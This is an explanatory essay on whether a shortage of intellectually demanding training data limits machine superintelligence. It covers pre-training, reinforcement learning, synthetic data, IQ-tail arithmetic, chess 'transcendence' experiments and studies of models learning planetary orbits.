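# Whether a shortage of intellectually demanding training data limits machine superintelligence

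## What AI systems learn from, and what makes data demanding

Large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn most of what they know from text that people wrote. Most of that text didn't take much thought to write. A small part records the best work of scientists, mathematicians and other experts, and none of it comes from a mind more capable than a human one. Some researchers expect machine intelligence to level off near the human level because it will lack harder material to learn from. Others expect the shortage only to slow progress, or to leave AI brilliant in some fields and mediocre in others, or to make hardly any difference. Who is right affects how soon, if ever, people should expect machines that far outthink them, and many forecasts of AI risk depend on that.

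### How a model learns

Training begins with pre-training, in which the model works through a passage one token at a time. A token is a unit of text, about three quarters of an English word. At each point, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the token that does come next would have had a slightly higher probability. The usual measure of error is log₂(1/p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct token. A probability of one half gives an error of 1 bit, and a probability of one in a thousand gives an error of about 10 bits.

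Suppose a model has to predict what follows "17 × 24 =". If it has learned only that a number follows an equals sign, it will spread its guesses over hundreds of numbers. If it gives 408 a probability of one in a thousand, its loss, the penalty that training reduces, is about 10 bits. A model that can multiply gives 408 nearly all the probability, so its loss is close to zero. Over many sums, multiplying is the best way to predict the text, so training pushes the weights in that direction without anyone programming multiplication into the model. This effect is why people hope to get intelligence out of text. It is also why they worry about data, since a text can push a model only towards skills that help to predict it.

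OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives the amount of training text as more than 10 trillion tokens, roughly the length of 75 million books. The text includes general web pages, reference works, technical documentation and source code. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives the same range and also lists physical texts that the company acquired.

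After pre-training, developers refine the model, and much of that work is now reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, often many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. For some tasks the grader can be a verifier, a procedure that checks whether an answer is right, such as a proof checker or a set of software tests. Someone still has to supply the problem and the check, but not a written solution for the model to copy.

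Making tasks for post-training takes a lot of work. *There is no posttraining data commons* (Hall, 2026) observes that pre-training uses up documents while post-training uses up tasks, and that people have left behind far fewer tasks than documents. A task needs a world to act in, an intent, tools and a grader. In programming, the world is a program's code at some moment, the intent is a bug report, the tools are the ones any programmer uses, and the grader is a set of tests the code must pass. Even in programming, most of the raw material is unusable. SWE-bench, a well-known set of programming tasks for testing models, started from about 90,000 proposed code changes in 12 open-source projects. Only about one in eight had the necessary parts, and four fifths of those could not be made to run, which left 2,294. OpenAI later hired 93 developers to review 1,699 of these tasks, and they flagged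 more than two thirds for vague instructions, unfair tests or other serious faults.

Developers have put up with the trouble because the method works. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a study mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, reports that the stages after general pre-training have begun to use as much computing power as pre-training itself, and even more.

The remaining source is synthetic data, which is training data produced by a model. OpenAI names GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as sources of such data for GPT-6 Astra, and uses other specialised models to produce data for fields, languages and kinds of task where it is scarce. However, a model that trains repeatedly on its own raw output tends to stall or get worse. Genewein and colleagues think the output may work better as training data if the model first uses extra computing power to improve it.

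### What superintelligence means

A general superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans at most intellectual tasks. A narrow superintelligence does so in a single field, and such systems have existed for years. AlphaGo beat the world's best players at the board game Go, and AlphaFold predicts the folded shapes of proteins far better than any biologist could by hand.

Genewein and colleagues do not count either program as artificial superintelligence. To qualify, a system would have to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem, and do so perhaps ten times faster. The experts get only the technology of 2010, so that they cannot win by building a superintelligence first. A system that only matched human experts in every field would not qualify, though it would be well above what Genewein and colleagues call human-level AI,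 which matches the median person on most cognitive tasks.

The argument about data depends on where the bar for superintelligence is set. Millions of copies of an expert-level model, running fast and dividing up the work, might outperform a whole research field even if no single copy reasoned better than the people it learnt from. Genewein and colleagues treat this as a serious possibility. A limit on what one model can learn from human text would therefore not necessarily limit what a large organisation of such models could do.

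### What makes a text demanding

A text is demanding if predicting it well, or solving the problem it poses, takes expert-level thought or better, and this depends little on whether the text uses long words.

Anyone with ordinary social knowledge who reads the first two words of the chat message "Sorry, running late, there in 15" can guess most of the rest. The 15 is harder to guess, but a Nobel laureate would do no better than a teenager. A model soon learns what it can from such messages, and another billion of them add little.

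A textbook proof is a different matter. Euclid's argument that the prime numbers never run out begins by supposing that they do, multiplies all of them together and adds one. To someone who cannot follow the argument, almost any next line looks possible. Someone who can follow it knows what is coming: dividing the new number by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1, so its prime factors must be missing from the list, which was supposed to be complete. Understanding makes the text predictable, and so training on prediction rewards understanding. (Euclid's proof itself is a poor exercise by now, since it appears in so many places that a model can simply memorise it. Unfamiliar proofs do more.)

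Data can be hard to predict and still exercise hardly any thought. If a laboratory gives an untested compound to 40 mice and publishes a table of their 40 blood readings, most of the digits will be effectively random to any reader, even if the experiment is brilliant and the paper important. A model's prediction error on the table starts high and stays high.

A high error therefore does not show that text is demanding, since the table would have the highest error of the three. Text is demanding to the extent that a better thinker could remove more of the error. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) formalizes a related idea. It divides the information in a body of data into epiplexity, the structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract, and content that stays unpredictable to that learner. As a rough measure of epiplexity, Finzi and colleagues plot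 the model's error during training and take the area between the curve and the level where it settles. For a model that already writes fluent English, the curve would probably flatten quickly on chat messages, stay nearly flat throughout on random readings, and keep falling for a long time on varied proofs. Epiplexity is related to difficulty but not the same, because data can have plenty of structure that takes no expert to find. Finzi and colleagues also warn that a high score does not guarantee usefulness for any particular task.

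In their account, what counts as structure depends on the learner. The output of a good random-number program looks like noise to any practical observer without the starting key, although a simple rule generates all of it. The mouse readings could be similar. If they follow from an undiscovered regularity in mouse biology, a table that looks like noise to today's scientists would be demanding material for a better one. Proteins were a similar case, because biologists could rarely work out a protein's shape from its chemical sequence until AlphaFold learnt to do it from many measured examples. Data that calls for more than human thought may therefore already exist, more in measurements than in prose.

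### Quantity, quality and coverage

"Running out of data" can mean several things. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, separates three kinds of shortage:

- Quantity: developers need more of what they already have, such as more encyclopedia articles or more programming tasks of the same difficulty.
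- Quality: they need data that shows the same skills at a higher average level, such as an expert's step-by-step solutions to hard mathematical problems.
- Coverage: they need data on knowledge or skills that the collection lacks, such as how to operate the machines in a factory. A collection full of finished financial spreadsheets has a gap of this kind if nothing in it shows how an analyst builds one.

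People can fill a gap in coverage as long as somebody has the skill, though it may be slow and expensive. OpenAI worked with experienced professionals to create examples of real office work, and a developer could in principle do the same for every trade. More data of the same quality helps a model reach the level of that data, but there is no obvious reason it should take the model far beyond it. People can raise the quality of data only up to a point. Forethought uses the term "human-quality ceiling" for the best data that developers can easily get from human experts or from things that humans have built. Developers can improve data below the ceiling by capturing skill that already exists, but above it there is no expert to record, so someone or something has to construct better examples from scratch.

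The question about superintelligence is therefore mainly about data quality, particularly at the top end. Filtering junk out of a web crawl raises the average quality but adds no harder pages. The categories do overlap. If a model needs thousands of examples to master an idea, a shortage of excellent material is also a shortage of quantity. And when an AI system invents a technique, Forethought counts the lack of textbooks on it as a gap in coverage, though no human could have written them at the time.

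### A cap, a delay and uneven ability

People who say data limits AI may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

A delay is an obstacle that more computing power and effort can overcome, while a cap is a level that they cannot raise. Genewein and colleagues make this distinction when they discuss the "data wall", the point at which developers run out of suitable new text. They think the wall could slow progress in the coming years, but they do not expect it to be a fundamental barrier if developers can generate data through simulation and practice as fast as they add computing power. They separately discuss the hypothesis that a system trained on human concepts cannot form new ones. If true, this would be a cap, at least on any single system.

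A cap on AI progress and a long delay would look much the same while they were happening. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) presents scenarios for 2030 developed by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body. The historical parallel for a stall in AI progress is the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at around 500 knots. The parallel for a mere slowdown is the discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s. But even aircraft speed had not reached an absolute limit, since Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound for decades, and other airliners stayed slower largely because of cost. If AI progress were flat for a few years, it would be similarly unclear whether the limit was absolute or only expensive to exceed.

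The unevenness of AI ability across fields is not in dispute, and it is compatible with a cap on progress, a delay or neither. Recent results listed by Genewein and colleagues include a proof about when solutions to the equations of fluid flow break down, and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. Yet when Anthropic assessed in September 2026 whether its model Claude Mythos 5.1 could replace leading specialists in developing new chemical and biological weapons, it found weak original ideas and poor strategic judgment. Data is plausibly part of the explanation, since proofs and programs can be checked quickly, unlike a plan for years of laboratory work. If so, AI could go far beyond human ability in one field while staying near the level of its human sources in another, and anyone who claims there is a cap has to specify the field.

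### Where the positions part

There are three positions in the debate. The first is that human data caps machine intelligence, because a model that learns from human work ends up near the best of that work. The second is that human data sets no cap, because machines can start from it and go on to harder material. The third is that machines can go further, but not by learning from text. To reach superintelligence, they would have to act in the world and learn from the results, and the pace of real events would limit how fast they could learn.

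Their disagreement comes down to four points:

1. How much demanding data exists, and how much skill models get out of it.
2. Whether machines can make data harder than anything people have written.
3. Whether skill on problems with checkable answers carries over to work that no verifier can grade.
4. Whether each step beyond human level costs more than the one before.

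## The case that human data caps machine intelligence

The argument for a cap has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A model that learns to predict text learns to reproduce the processes that wrote it, which are mostly people thinking.
2. Nobody far above the human range wrote any of the text.
3. A model can go some way beyond its examples, but it becomes less reliable the further it goes.
4. Its ability therefore levels off not far above that of the best humans.

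On this argument, more computing power wouldn't help, because it would only make models imitate human writing more faithfully. The argument is a good account of what pre-training can do by itself but a much weaker account of what machines can do, mostly because developers no longer train models only to predict what people wrote.

### The simulated author

Roger Dearnaley makes this case in detail in *LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM* (2023). "FOOM" is slang for AI improving itself so fast that it far surpasses human ability within a few years or even months. Dearnaley doubts that large language models (LLMs) can easily do this, because of what they learn to imitate.

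He describes a model as a simulator of authors. It continues a teenager's forum post as a teenager might, and a physics paper as a physicist might. A bigger model can simulate a more capable author, but it will still simulate an ordinary one when the text seems to be by one. A huge model might have a superhuman ability to portray an average person, better than any novelist or improvising actor, but the person it portrayed would still solve problems like an average person.

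Dearnaley then imagines a model with enough computing capacity to simulate someone with an IQ of 1000. After pre-training it would never do so, because its training data includes nothing written by such a person. It might still beat human writers at producing polished text quickly. Groups of people draft, argue over and revise Wikipedia articles and scientific papers over a long time, and a large enough model could learn to produce text of that standard in one go. Dearnaley thinks this would be valuable but expects such gains to run out.

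Developers can also tune or prompt the model to simulate someone cleverer than anyone whose writing is in its training data. That data includes a little text from people with IQs up to about 160. Dearnaley guesses, without experimental evidence, that a model could extrapolate from there to an IQ of 180 probably, 200 maybe and 220 perhaps, or 240 to be generous.

He expects extrapolation to fail beyond that point because greater intelligence has several kinds of effect, and the ones that matter most are the hardest to predict from below:

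- Zeroth-order effects: the more intelligent system solves the same problems faster and with fewer mistakes.
- First-order effects: it knows more words and more skills, and reliably solves problems that the less intelligent system solves only occasionally.
- Second-order effects: it sometimes solves problems that the less intelligent system had practically no chance of solving.
- Third-order effects: these new abilities combine with one another, and with the old ones, in ways that are not obvious.
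- Fourth-order and higher effects: it grows up among equals, with teachers, colleagues and predecessors as intelligent as itself.

A screenwriter of average ability can write a character who multiplies long numbers instantly and has read the whole library, but can't write out that character's proof of an unsolved theorem without finding the proof. Dearnaley observes that geniuses in films tend to make the same predictable mistakes, and he suspects that a model's attempt to imitate a mind far more intelligent than its sources would be unconvincing for similar reasons.

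He thinks models could go further if the simulated people with IQs of 240 wrote at least an Internet's worth of new text, developers trained a new model on it, and the process repeated. He thinks each round would cost more than the last, but his argument supports only a long delay, except for a model that never gets the new text.

### How thin the top of the range is

Test makers set IQ scores so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 15. If scores follow the normal distribution, the share of people above a given score falls quickly as the score rises. The last column below shows how much of a 10-trillion-token collection the people above each score would have written if everyone wrote the same amount.

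| IQ above | Standard deviations above average | Share of people | People out of 8 billion | Tokens out of 10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 2 | 1 in 44 | 182 million | 228 billion |
| 145 | 3 | 1 in 741 | 10.8 million | 13.5 billion |
| 160 | 4 | 1 in 31,600 | 253,000 | 317 million |

Raising the IQ threshold from 130 to 145 cuts the number of people by a factor of 17, and raising it to 160 cuts it by another factor of 43. The 317 million tokens in the bottom row would fill about 2,400 books, in a collection equivalent to 75 million books. The true share is surely larger, since scholars write more than most people and developers favour good text, but even a share a hundred times larger would be only about 0.3%.

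IQ is not much use as a scale above 160. A score is a rank, so 145 means doing better than about 99.9% of people of the same age. Test makers establish the ranks by testing a few thousand people, and a sample that size usually contains nobody above 160, the highest score most tests report. On the normal curve, an IQ of 200 would occur in one person in 76 billion, and an IQ of 240 in one in about 200 billion billion. Because scores don't measure amounts, a score of 200 doesn't mean twice the intelligence of a score of 100. Dearnaley is aware of the problem and ties his numbers to computing power instead so that he can calculate with them, stipulating that a model needs at least 2.4 times as many parameters (adjustable numbers) to simulate an IQ of 240 as to simulate an IQ of 100.

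IQ is also an imperfect guide to who does the most demanding work. When the psychologist Lewis Terman recruited gifted Californian schoolchildren for a study in the 1920s, he turned away William Shockley and Luis Alvarez because their scores were too low. Both later won the Nobel Prize in Physics. The argument depends on how much text records the best human thinking. Such text is scarce too, though the normal curve can't show how scarce.

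The second premise is true of individual authors, since nobody has written anything from far above the human range. It is less true of data in general, which includes measurements such as the protein data used to train AlphaFold. Chess and Go programs have for years produced better games than any human, and AI systems now write proofs that mathematicians had failed to find. The premise therefore fits existing human writing better than it fits the data future models will learn from.

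### Likely text and true text

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) collect a good deal of evidence that models imitate authors. They argue that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training mostly selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. When a user asked Claude why humans crave sugar, for example, it wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies", as a human author would. They also cite Lu and colleagues (2025), who found a pattern of activity inside models that marks out the assistant character. The same pattern exists before post-training, when it seems to represent human characters who resemble an assistant.

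If later training only picks out a human-like character, the model's abilities may stay human-like too. Marks and colleagues don't draw that conclusion. They cite Guo and colleagues (2025), who found that models struggle to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their pre-training text, but also Donoway and colleagues (2025), who found that small models trained on hard chess puzzles seem to gain new abilities. Marks and colleagues expect developers to add more from scratch as they scale up post-training. A model with a human-like personality could also have superhuman skill, so evidence about personality is only weak evidence about ability.

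Some AI researchers also object to relying on prediction because a predictor is trained to produce what someone is likely to write, which is not always true. Suppose a model had worked out a cure for Alzheimer's disease from the papers in its training text, and was asked to complete the sentence "The cure for Alzheimer's disease is". In today's writing, that sentence usually goes on to say that no cure is known. A good predictor will give that continuation a high probability, and a better predictor will give it an even higher one.

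Changing the prompt may not help much. If the sentence appears in a "medical textbook from 2050", the most likely author is a novelist or someone experimenting with a chatbot. Training the model to answer questions makes it predict an assistant's words instead, but a well-informed assistant would also say that no cure is known. To elicit the discovery, the user might have to put so much detail into the prompt that they had almost made it themselves.

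Text alone would also leave even a perfect reasoner unsure about some things. Many different accounts of the world can fit the same documents, especially when the documents have millions of authors and plenty of mistakes. Scientists choose between rival accounts by running experiments, which a model that only reads cannot do.

For everyday skills, the likeliest text is mostly also correct. People usually write the right answer after "17 × 24 =", so pre-training can teach arithmetic. At the edge of knowledge, where most writers are wrong or don't know, the likeliest text is often not correct. That is a serious objection to the hope that pre-training alone will produce superintelligence, although defenders reply that predicting a text can take more understanding than writing it did. The objection is much weaker against reinforcement learning, which can reward an answer for being right even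 if nobody would have expected it. Reinforcement learning is instead limited by what the grader can judge.

### Copies that outperform their sources

A model can also outperform the people it imitates without any new insight. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this with chess in *Transcendence*. They trained small models to predict the next move in games from the website Lichess, using only games by players below a certain rating. The models were given only the written moves and results, not the board or the rules. They then rated each model over 300 games against a standard chess program.

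The model that learned from players rated up to 1000 reached nearly 1500, and the one that learned from players rated up to 1300 reached about 1500. The model that learned from players rated up to 1500 did no better than the best players it learned from.

The gains came from a kind of voting. Suppose that in some position 40% of players find the best move, and the other 60% split evenly between six different blunders. A faithful copy of the group plays the best move 40% of the time, while a copy that always picks its most probable move plays it every time. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, a faithful copy can never beat the best player it learned from, because its average score is the average of the players' scores. The models therefore needed a low "temperature", which makes them choose the most probable move more often.

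Voting removes mistakes that people don't share, but it can't produce a move that hardly anyone sees. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like one rated 1500 who makes random errors, but that a player rated 1500 doesn't play like an error-prone one rated 2000. As evidence, they found less variety in the stronger group's moves. If the same holds near the top of human ability, imitation would add little there, as the argument for a cap predicts. The experiment is only weak evidence for that, because all the ratings belong to amateurs and the models may all have finished near 1500 partly because they were small, at 50 million parameters each.

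Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, add two other ways a model can outperform its sources. They trained models on paragraphs by simulated experts about a fictional world. In the first experiment, which again tested voting, 100 experts each had only 20% of the facts right but made different mistakes, and the model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly. A model can also learn which experts to follow on each subject, if experts write more about what they know than about what they don't. And it can combine facts from different experts. If one expert knows where a person was born and another knows who governs that town, the model may be able to name the governor of the person's birthplace when neither expert could.

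So a model that only imitates could match the best specialist in every field, make fewer mistakes and connect work that no single person has read. No human comes close to that range, so "not far above the best humans" is too low a ceiling if the comparison is with any one person. It may still be right for the hardest single step in a piece of reasoning. Zhang and colleagues caution that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions that a human expert could not.

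### Intelligence as accumulated culture

The essay *Limits to Learning* tries to extend the argument from language models to every kind of learner. It draws on Joseph Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), which traces human achievement largely to culture. A person today can count to a hundred, use a zero and calculate a percentage, but almost nobody would have invented any of these alone. Romans were as clever as modern Europeans, yet the West mainly used Roman numerals for more than a thousand years. European explorers starved in the Arctic because they lacked the knowledge that let the Inuit live there. Einstein already had Maxwell's equations, Riemann's geometry and the results of the Michelson–Morley experiment.

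According to the essay, people surpass other animals mainly because they copy what earlier people discovered. Once they have copied everything available, they must rely on trial and error, which is slow and mostly fails. Machines face the same problem. Scaling laws, the fitted formulas for how prediction error falls as models and data grow, show diminishing returns from enlarging a model without giving it more data. The essay illustrates the point with a choice between having an IQ of 200 and having every research paper from the next fifty years. AlphaGo Zero surpassed centuries of human Go in days, but it could generate as many games as it needed by playing itself, and the essay argues that no such supply of data exists for the world in general.

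The essay overstates its case in calling the difference in individual intelligence between humans and chimpanzees "small to none". The learner matters as well as the data. Chimpanzees raised among people do not learn to read and calculate as children do, and by the essay's own account, human brains evolved to absorb culture quickly.

The bigger problem is that the history of culture is a poor precedent for a cap. People developed algebra without a superior being to teach them. Each generation learned from the one before, tried new things and kept some of what worked, so people came to know far more than their first teachers even though their ability stayed roughly constant. This history supports a limit on the speed of progress, and perhaps on what any individual can do alone. *Limits to Learning* accepts that a machine could surpass a human, and warns that large groups of AI agents could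 build up a culture of their own.

### How far skill stretches beyond the examples

The third premise, that reliability falls with distance, has some direct evidence. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, took six sets of test questions and worked out how hard each question was from the results of thousands of language models. They used a method from educational testing that gives each question a difficulty β and each model an ability θ. The chance of a correct answer is

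1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)).

A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a question has an even chance of answering it correctly, and a model that is two units more able is right 88% of the time. Kordi and colleagues sorted each set of questions into ten groups from easiest to hardest, trained a model on one group and tested it on the other nine. They repeated this with seven models of up to 14 billion parameters.

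Training helped most on questions about as hard as the training questions, and helped less as the gap in difficulty grew. In one large set of academic questions, a model trained on the easiest tenth did well on the neighbouring groups, but its performance deteriorated from about the middle of the range upwards. Across large gaps, training sometimes left a model worse than before. Hase and colleagues (2024), however, had earlier found that easy training questions often prepared models for hard ones almost as well as hard questions did. Kordi and colleagues think this result is partly due to coarse groupings and human judgments of difficulty, which often don't match what models find hard.

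This result fits the premise but shows little about superintelligence. Performance also declined in the other direction, with models trained on the hardest questions often gaining nothing on easy ones or getting worse. A mathematician who practises hard problems doesn't forget how to do easy ones, so the experiment may partly measure a mismatch between kinds of question. The training sets were also small, with about 75 to 1,200 questions in each group, and people had already answered every question.

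The AI researcher Jeremy Howard reports something similar from his own work. In *Podcast: Jeremy Howard Is Bearish on LLMs*, he says models are good at combining what they have seen but cannot go outside it, and that he sees them fail many times a day when he works on something new. He adds that the training material is so large, and can be combined in so many ways, that nobody yet knows how much a model could do without leaving it. This weakens the case for placing the cap just above the best humans, because much of what people call discovery may turn out to be combinations nobody had tried.

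### Where a machine can check the answer

Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion also depends on the model having nothing else to learn from. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) argues that models grow more alike as they improve because they all approach the same fixed body of human text, but it leaves open whether this will continue when reinforcement learning and synthetic data change what they learn from.

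Several people accept that human text has limits but do not think it caps machine intelligence. *Foom & Doom 1* predicts that language models will not reach superintelligence, but that a more brain-like kind of AI will. Crouse (2025), in *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*, reports that David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, think the knowledge available from human data in mathematics, coding and science is close to its limit. They propose learning from experience as the route to superhuman intelligence.

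Dearnaley added what he called a significant proviso after publishing his post. In mathematics, simulated physical tasks and perhaps coding, a computer can check results quickly, reliably and at a reasonable cost. He wrote that developers in these fields might be able to generate good training data automatically and raise performance far above the human level.

This concession removes nearly the whole argument for those fields, because reinforcement learning doesn't need a written solution to copy. Extrapolation doesn't have to be reliable either. If a model fails 999 times out of 1,000 on a problem just beyond its ability, training can use the one success to improve the model slightly. Repeating this process can enable the model to solve problems that it couldn't have reached in one step.

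Dearnaley still applies the argument to fields without this kind of feedback. He suspects that too few fields offer it to produce a general superintelligence, or even to cover all the scientific and engineering skills rapid self-improvement would need. AI mathematicians with an "IQ of 1000" might therefore arrive long before equally capable AI scientists in fields where it takes much longer to find out whether research is correct and valuable. Human data could still cap AI in those fields, but only if what models learn from checkable problems doesn't carry over to them.

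## The case that human data sets no ceiling

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting what someone will write next can take more intelligence than writing it did. Since pre-training rewards prediction, he concludes that training on human text keeps rewarding greater ability well past the human level. This contradicts the argument for a cap, which assumes that a model needs to be only about as capable as people to predict them. Yudkowsky is right about the reward. The inference that training will produce the ability it rewards is weaker, and experiments testing it have had mixed results.

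### Why prediction can be harder than writing

The simplest cases are lists that give a result before the numbers it was computed from. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors, and one line begins with 8,051. Whoever wrote the page started with 83 and 97 and multiplied them. A model that reads from left to right sees 8,051 first and has to factor it to predict the rest.

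Hash functions are an extreme case. A hash function quickly turns any text into a short string of characters, but the only practical way to reverse a good one is to try possible texts one after another. Some web pages list hashes followed by the texts that produced them. If the text is eight random lower-case letters, there are 26⁸, or about 209 billion, possibilities, and a model that cannot reverse the hash has a loss of about 38 bits on the text, while one that could would have almost none. Nobody expects a language model to learn this, but the example refutes the claim that a predictor never needs to be cleverer than its source.

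More important cases arise when people write down things they could not have foreseen. *Aren’t AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, a page in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the hypothetical example of a doctor's report on a patient who became confused and shaky on the third day in hospital. The report includes the level of ammonia in the patient's blood, which the doctor only has to copy from the laboratory's result but the model has to guess from the symptoms. The model gives "elevated" a probability of 70% and "normal" 20%, and the next word turns out to be "normal". The loss is log₂(1/0.2), or 2.3 bits, compared with 0.5 bits if "elevated" had been correct. Training then slightly strengthens whatever in the model favoured "normal". Over many reports, the model learns some medicine this way, possibly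 including patterns that no doctor has noticed. It can learn in the same way from the results sections of scientific papers.

Another page, *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?* from If Anyone Builds It, uses the example of the astronomer Tycho Brahe. In the late 16th century Brahe spent years recording the positions of the planets, but he never worked out the law behind them. Johannes Kepler later used those records to discover that Mars moves in an ellipse. Suppose a model had read only texts written up to 1601, the year Brahe died, and had to predict each entry in his journal. Every couple of years Mars appears to move backwards across the sky for a while, and the model would have a lower loss if it could predict when. Training would strengthen any part of the model that helped with this prediction, even though Brahe could not have made it himself. Kepler made progress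 in a similar way, giving up one theory of Mars because it missed some of Brahe's positions by 8 arcminutes, about a quarter of the width of the full Moon.

Yudkowsky adds that a model has to predict people's mistakes, which can take more understanding than making them. It also has to predict sentences in one quick pass, even though a writer may have spent days revising them.

### What training rewards and what it finds

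These examples show that the training goal rewards superhuman ability, but not that training produces that ability or that users can get the model to apply it.

One reply to Yudkowsky describes a game of rock-paper-scissors in which players see their opponent's move in advance, but in encrypted form. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, which is extremely hard, but a program trained on the game would almost certainly end up winning a third of the time, like any beginner. We can therefore infer very little about what the program will learn from how hard perfect play is. Similarly, human brains predict their next sensory input, and doing that perfectly would take a complete knowledge of physics, but nobody infers that brains have no limits.

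The value of an insight for prediction also depends on how much of the training text it helps predict. Suppose Brahe's journals make up a million tokens in a collection of 10 trillion, and understanding planetary motion would save 3 bits on each of them, or 3 million bits in total. Predicting the whole collection better by a thousandth of a bit per token would save 10 billion bits, over 3,000 times as much. A model with limited capacity will probably learn the second kind of improvement first. These numbers are invented, but most human text is more like chat messages than Brahe's journals. The predictor argument therefore doesn't eliminate the shortage of demanding data. Superhuman thought would help predict human text, but only slightly on average, unless developers select the passages where it helps most.

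*If Anyone Builds It* makes the same distinction. It claims only that training on human text could in principle produce a model that surpasses people, and says modern language models seem "not quite there yet". A footnote supports this with studies in which models learned the paths of planets but failed to apply Newton's laws.

### Orbits without gravity

The best known of these studies closely resembles the Brahe example. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) used Newton's laws to simulate 10 million solar systems, and trained a model with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. The model was specialised for this task and was not trained on ordinary text. Its predictions were almost perfect, even for solar systems outside its training data. Its R², a measure of fit that equals 1 when predictions are perfect, was above 0.9999.

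Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the model had also learned why planets move as they do. According to Newton, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. The researchers gave the model 1% of the correct forces for our solar system and trained it to predict the rest. That should have been nearly enough for a model that already represented gravity, but its predictions were poor.

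They also trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems, and then ran a program that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. The program found a different law for each of five samples of solar systems, and all five were nonsense. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When the researchers instead trained a model on the true masses, velocities and positions, the same procedure found Newton's law every time.

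Vafa and colleagues saw something similar in Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing tiles on a 64-square board. Models trained on lists of moves nearly always proposed legal ones. When the researchers trained a model to reconstruct the board from the moves, it often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the right one. The model had learned little about the board beyond what it needed to predict legal moves.

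*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the orbit model's failure to how its data was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each with its own token. The tokens did not indicate that interval 3,500 lies next to interval 3,501, and by the end of training the model had only partly learned which intervals were neighbours. Without a reliable measure of distance, it could hardly compute a force that depends on it.

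Liu and colleagues therefore gave their own model the coordinates as ordinary numbers. During training, they also added small random errors to the past positions to make the model robust to its own errors when predicting many steps ahead. These changes improved its predictions, but it still didn't learn Newton's law. When the model was given up to 100 past positions, its internal activity encoded the dimensions of each ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). It had apparently learned to fit an ellipse to the path so far and continue the curve, as Kepler might have done.

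The researchers then limited the model's input to the last two positions, which are too few to determine an ellipse by geometry alone but enough to apply Newton's laws over a short interval. The model now encoded the force almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.999. But its predictions were worse than those of the model given more positions, because a curve through many points is less sensitive to small errors.

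This result is more favorable to the Brahe example than the first study's. A model trained only on planetary positions came to represent ellipses, which Brahe never discovered. It did not go on to learn Newton's law, but the law would not have helped its predictions, since fitting ellipses worked better. Newton's law is more useful when one rule has to cover tides, falling stones and the small pulls that planets exert on one another, and neither study's training data included any of these. A model trained on more varied data might learn the law, though neither study tested that.

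Liu and colleagues are less hopeful. They think developers will have to design models to look for simple, local mechanisms, because otherwise the models will fit curves to the past and fail in unfamiliar situations. Their own success relied on a good deal of human knowledge. They chose the two-position limit because they knew it suited Newton's laws, and they found the force inside the model because they knew what to look for. Their data was also simpler than that of Vafa and colleagues, with one planet at a time circling a sun of fixed mass.

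### Drawing the ability out

Even if training produces superhuman ability, a model that continues text in the most likely way may not show it, as in the example of the cure for Alzheimer's disease.

In March 2023, the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel suggested to Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, that predicting the next token might let a model match people but never surpass them. Sutskever replied that users could ask a sufficiently capable model what a person of great insight, wisdom and ability would do. Such a person might not exist, but the model could extrapolate from real people. He argued that to predict people well, a model has to understand what produces their behaviour, including their thoughts, feelings and ideas, and that it could then work out how someone with far greater mental ability would behave.

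Sutskever thought this would work to a decent degree, though not indefinitely. Dearnaley also expects models to extrapolate some way past the cleverest people in their data, but the two differ over how far, and neither offers a measurement. The chess experiments by Zhang and colleagues don't settle how far models can extrapolate, because their models never saw the players' ratings, so nobody could ask them to play like someone stronger.

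A sceptical reply to Sutskever is that if prediction revealed the underlying reality so readily, developers could train on random video and radio recordings, which are practically unlimited. Instead, they go to great lengths to get human text, because people have already observed much of the world and condensed what they found. Past the edge of human knowledge, a model has to do this itself and will probably need far more data for each thing it learns. This suggests that progress slows beyond the human level, but it doesn't show that progress stops.

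Sutskever later put less weight on scaling. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports his view that an age of scaling ran from about 2020 to 2025 and another age of research would follow. In that interview, also with Patel, he discussed why people generalise better than models do. This is consistent with what he said in 2023, because a better learner might get more out of the same text.

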